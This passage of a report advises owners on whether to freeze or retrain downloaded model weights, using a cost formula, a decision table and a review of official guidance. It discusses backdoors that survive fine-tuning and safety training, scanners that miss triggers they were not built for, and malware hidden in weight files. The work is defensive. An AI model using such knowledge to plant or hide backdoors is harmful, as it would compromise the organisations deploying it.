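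A valid signature removes from p in the formula the chance that someone altered the model after its release. Suppose the 2% in the worked case consists of a 0.5% chance that the publisher released a compromised model and a 1.5% chance that someone altered it later. The signature then reduces p to 0.5%. At that value, freezing costs 5 and full fine-tuning costs 9.5, so an owner who would have retrained an unverified copy should freeze a verified one.

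A known publisher's reputation is the owner's main evidence about the 0.5% that remains. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) cautions that a publisher's home country doesn't prove that its model is technically independent. A company can build its model on someone else's weights and inherit their faults, and a fine-tune of unknown origin isn't trustworthy just because its base model is famous. The owner therefore needs the model's lineage, which is the list of earlier models and adapters that went into it, with a signature for each if possible.

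Compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model changes its hash, so the owner has to verify the download before doing any of these and record a new hash afterwards. The joint guidance recommends keeping a registry of the exact versions the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The owner can use it to detect later tampering with stored models, including those the organisation trained itself.

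A clean scan can lower p further, but how much depends on the attack. If Microsoft's scanner for language models caught real backdoors at the same rate as in its tests (41 of 47) and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce p from 2% to about 0.26%, and freezing would be the cheapest option in the worked case. If it caught only a fifth of them, because attackers used triggers it wasn't built for, p would still be 1.6% and fine-tuning would remain slightly cheaper than freezing.

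The owner can also reduce L. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that a hostile output does less harm. If a coding agent can't reach credentials or the open internet, L might be 100 instead of 1,000. At p = 2%, freezing would then cost 2 and full fine-tuning would cost 8.6. Training from scratch never has the lowest cost at this value of L, because full fine-tuning would cost only 38 even if the base were certainly compromised. In this example, restricting what the agent can do saves more than either kind of training could, and it also reduces the harm from faults that no one has thought of yet.

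### The safer choice by situation

In this table, a trusted base model has a verified signature, a known lineage and a publisher the owner has reason to trust. Trusted data are data that no outsider could have altered.

| Situation | Safer choice | Check to run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted base and data, few examples | Freeze the base and train a head or small adapter | Accuracy on inputs from a different source |
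| Trusted base and data, many examples | Train the head first, then every layer | Refusals and resistance to altered inputs, compared with the base |
| Trusted base, untrusted data | Filter the data first, then choose by type of model | Train on separate parts of the data and compare the results |
| Untrusted base, trusted data, few examples | Replace the base with a verified one and freeze it | Hash of every file, then accuracy |
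| Untrusted base, trusted data, many examples | Replace the base; failing that, repair it or train from scratch | Trigger search and behaviour tests on the finished model |
| Untrusted base and data | Replace the base and filter the data before training | Monitoring of inputs and outputs in use |
| Public weights, outsiders supply inputs | Retrain every layer if the data allow it | Attack the finished model with inputs computed on the public base |
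| Secret weights, trusted base | Freeze, unless accuracy requires more | Who can read the stored weights |
| Sensitive records in a private base | Retrain the base without them or with differential privacy | Membership inference on known training records |
| Sensitive new records, trusted base | Train a small adapter briefly, with differential privacy if a guarantee is necessary | Membership inference that compares the model with its base |
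| Sensitive new records, untrusted base | Replace the base before training on them | Plant invented records and try to extract them |

The choice is hardest when the training data is untrusted, because the evidence differs by type of model. Retraining every layer makes an image model harder to poison, but freezing layers helps a chat model keep refusing harmful requests when a few training examples are harmful. The data still needs good filtering in either case.

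The check for that row is what the joint guidance calls an ensemble method. The owner trains several models on different parts of the data and looks for one that behaves differently from the others. This can reveal data that make a model worse in general, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the owner doesn't know.

For an untrusted base, the recommendation in the table is to replace the model rather than fully fine-tune it, even when data are plentiful. An owner who can download a verified copy of a similar model has little reason to take a risk on s. Fine-tuning the doubtful model makes sense mainly when it has some ability that no trusted model offers, as with the compromised Galician model, and even then repair methods are worth trying first.

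Many real cases fall into several rows. For example, a hospital might have 500 labelled scans and a signed public base model. The small dataset and the sensitive records are reasons to freeze the base. The public weights are a reason to retrain it, because an outsider could use them to compute an adversarial scan. But the hospital's own machines supply every image, so the outsider would have no easy way to submit that scan. The hospital should freeze the base, train a small head and test the result on scans from another hospital.

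The choice is different when the same base is used in a door lock that recognises faces, because anyone can hold a picture up to the camera. The owner should retrain the base to move its features away from the public ones, ideally with a method such as Renofeation. If that lowers accuracy too much, requiring a badge as well as a face would reduce the expected loss from an attack without changing the model.

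A company that finds an unknown uploader's fine-tune at the top of a coding benchmark should usually download the original model from its publisher instead, even though the original scores a few points lower. Fully fine-tuning the unknown model on the company's own code would cost more than downloading the original, and would leave any well-made backdoor in an agent that can run commands.

### What official guidance recommends

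Governments and companies have published a good deal of advice on using other people's models. In October 2025, Australia led Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in issuing joint guidance. It recommends reputable sources, file formats that can't execute code, hashes and signatures, and a bill of materials that lists a model's components and training sources. The March 2026 revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing whether models perform as expected, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

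The guidance's most relevant passage on the choice between freezing and retraining is a short one on "model refining". It recommends pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because changing the weights can disrupt malicious modifications, though it often reduces performance somewhat. One of the threats this is meant to counter is *stegomalware*, ordinary malicious code that an attacker hides in the numbers of the weight file. Fine-tuning could well scramble such code, whereas a frozen layer would keep it byte for byte, though the guidance doesn't mention freezing.

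The passage is risky as general advice on backdoors. It correctly states that these methods reduce some attacks, but it doesn't warn that they can also activate a fault, as compression did in Gloaguen and colleagues' model and fine-tuning does with a data trap. An agency that followed this advice and refined a suspect base model on sensitive records could cause the leak it was trying to prevent. A better version would advise owners to test the model before and after refining it, and to use data whose exposure would do little harm.

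NIST's taxonomy is more cautious about fine-tuning. It reports that latent backdoors can survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers on clean data, and that backdoors in pre-trained language models can persist through users' fine-tuning and further safety training. It calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem. But its sections on backdoors and supply chains give no advice on how many layers to freeze or what to do when data are too scarce for full retraining.

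A more practical NIST document is still in draft. Its outline (NIST, 2026) is for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive models. It proposes security controls for provenance, component authenticity and software integrity, but does not specify which weights to train. One of its two example systems screens job applicants' résumés and learns from later hiring decisions, so outsiders supply inputs that may also shape the next round of training. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the page still offered the January outline, although NIST had planned to publish a full draft by the middle of the year.

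The newest general advice comes from a paper that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026, which Scovetta (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. As Markovic reports, the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing shows how a model behaves but not what it is. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. This advice is sound and fits the formula well, because the owner can't lower an unsigned model's p by checking the file.

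The same paper warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks, but the joint guidance recommends fine-tuning and compression as protection against tampering. The warning applies mainly to a base model from a trustworthy publisher, where the protections are real and p is low, while the recommendation suits a base model that may contain hidden code or an ordinary backdoor. A company that reads only one document could easily apply its advice to the wrong kind of model.

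At least six national agencies have signed a separate guide for agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, published on 1 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it addresses the security risks of deploying agents, particularly in critical infrastructure and defence. L is largest in those settings, and owners there have the most to gain from limiting what a compromised model could do before they decide which layers to train.
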